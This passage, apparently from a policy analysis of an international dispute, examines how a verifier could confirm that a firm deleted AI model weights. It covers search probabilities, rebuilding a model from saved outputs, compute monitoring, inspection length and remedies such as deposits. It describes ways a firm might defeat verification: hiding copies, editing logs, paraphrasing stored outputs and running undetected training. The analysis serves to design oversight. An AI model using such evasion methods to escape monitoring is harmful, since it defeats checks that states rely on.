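Real searches are rarely that independent. The second search may well miss those 120 copies for the same reason the first did, such as a copy being in an employee's home. If the second search finds only 20% of what the first missed, 96 copies remain and the probability is still 12%. In the extreme case, 60% of hidden copies are in places that inspectors always check and the rest are in places they never check, so repeating the search would find nothing more.

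| Suspicion beforehand | After one clean search | After two independent searches | If the second finds only 20% of what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 30% | 15% | 6% | 12% |
| 60% | 38% | 19% | 32% |

State A should therefore spend its money on different kinds of search. Interviews, for example, might reveal a drive that a server scan could never reach. But the manager who hid the copy might also edit the logs and choose which staff the verifier meets, and then the server scan, the log review and the interviews could all fail together, so the verifier should choose the interviewees itself.

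The starting figure is a judgement, and it matters as much as the search. It might be 10% for a firm that reported its own mistake and 60% for one that had already lied about its files. The two states will disagree about this figure, so a treaty should not make the return of benefits depend on a calculated probability. The calculation is more useful for deciding whether another search is worth the cost.

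### Rebuilding from saved answers

If the firm has kept the answers it collected from State A's model, it can train on them again and doesn't need to hide any weights. The rebuilt model would have new weights and a new hash, so a search for the old files would miss it.

The 100 billion tokens of answers in the earlier example take up 0.4 TB, and ordinary compression might reduce that to about 0.1 TB. If State A's service kept a record of the answers it gave, State A can share it with the verifier, who can then search the firm's training data for the same passages. This search would miss answers that had been paraphrased or encrypted.

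Rebuilding a model requires computing power, which is easier to notice than a file, so workload monitoring is more useful here than against a stored copy. The earlier retraining run, which takes three hours and 20 minutes on all 10,000 accelerators, would take about two and a half days on 590 of them, or about 230 days on six. But even under Kimpson and colleagues' strictest conditions, the remaining uncertainty would be enough for someone to complete the whole run undetected within three days.

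The firm could also download its own published model anonymously and use it to generate new answers. Generating 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations, a third as many as training on them. Deleting the saved answers still helps, because those from State A's original model are probably better than the new ones, but it can't fully prevent rebuilding while the published model is online.

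### How long to keep watching

The sample order allows five years of inspections. Google's leftover data came to light about a year and a half after the company said it was gone, while Syria's weapons took more than 12 years to surface. State A would like to monitor indefinitely, but weights lose value as better models appear. If their value halves every year, they are worth about 3% of their original value after five years, and the risk may no longer justify the cost and intrusion of inspections.

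Five years of monitoring can also reduce State A's remaining 15% suspicion that the firm has a hidden copy. If the firm would use such a copy every year, and monitoring has a 30% chance of detecting each year's use, the chance of detecting nothing in five years is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Five years without a detection would then reduce the suspicion to about 3%. If the firm would never use the copy, those years would not reduce the suspicion at all, although State A would have suffered less harm in the meantime.

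Inspections should be most frequent in the first year, when the weights are most valuable and staff still remember where the files were. After that, the verifier could visit two or three times a year on random dates. Monitoring could end early if lawful models of the same quality became freely available. It should last longer if the model has dangerous abilities that don't become obsolete, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon.

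### When nobody can confirm the deletion

Under the earlier treaty clause, the verifier can confirm deletion once it has completed every check and found no covered file. Sometimes it won't be able to complete them, perhaps because a drive is missing or the firm has destroyed its logs. The right response depends largely on why the checks couldn't be completed.

| What the verifier finds | What to order |
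|---|---|
| A drive went missing in a documented office move | Another search by a different method, more inspections, and a deposit from State B |
| The firm destroyed logs or kept staff from being interviewed | Limits on computing, and no further return of benefits until it explains the gap |
| A copy reached someone outside State B | A ban on its use by the firm, help with tracing it, and compensation |

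Continued inspection is the mildest response and should accompany all the others. The firm would have to report every large training run in advance and keep the records needed to repeat it.

Rebuilding the distilled model takes only about 14% of what the firm's accelerators can do in a day, so a cap on the size of training runs that was low enough to prevent it would interfere with lawful work. Limiting *unexplained* computing would be better. MIRI suggests requiring data centres to log their chips' activity and rerunning some of it on hardware that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart also propose slowing the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the groups can run models but not train a large one together. That would hinder work on a trillion-parameter model but do much less to prevent rebuilding of the distilled one, which a single group of 128 could complete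 in 11 days.

Benefits can also return in stages without full confirmation, because an honest State B should not lose its chips permanently over one missing drive. State B might recover a quarter of its withheld chip deliveries after each year without a violation, and lose them all again if a concealed copy was found. The chemical weapons organisation restored Syria's suspended rights with many suspected sites still unvisited, so states sometimes accept good cooperation in place of certainty.

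Money is the last resort. In the earlier calculation, letting the firm keep the models for another three years was worth $72 million in licence fees, so a 15% chance that it has secretly kept them is worth about $11 million. A tribunal would probably refuse to award that, since Article 36 covers only damage that has occurred. The two states could instead agree that State B will deposit $72 million with a neutral bank. State B would get the money back with interest if the verifier found no copy for five years, and would forfeit it otherwise. The agreement should say that forfeiting the deposit does not end the duty to delete, or the firm could treat the deposit as the price of keeping the weights.
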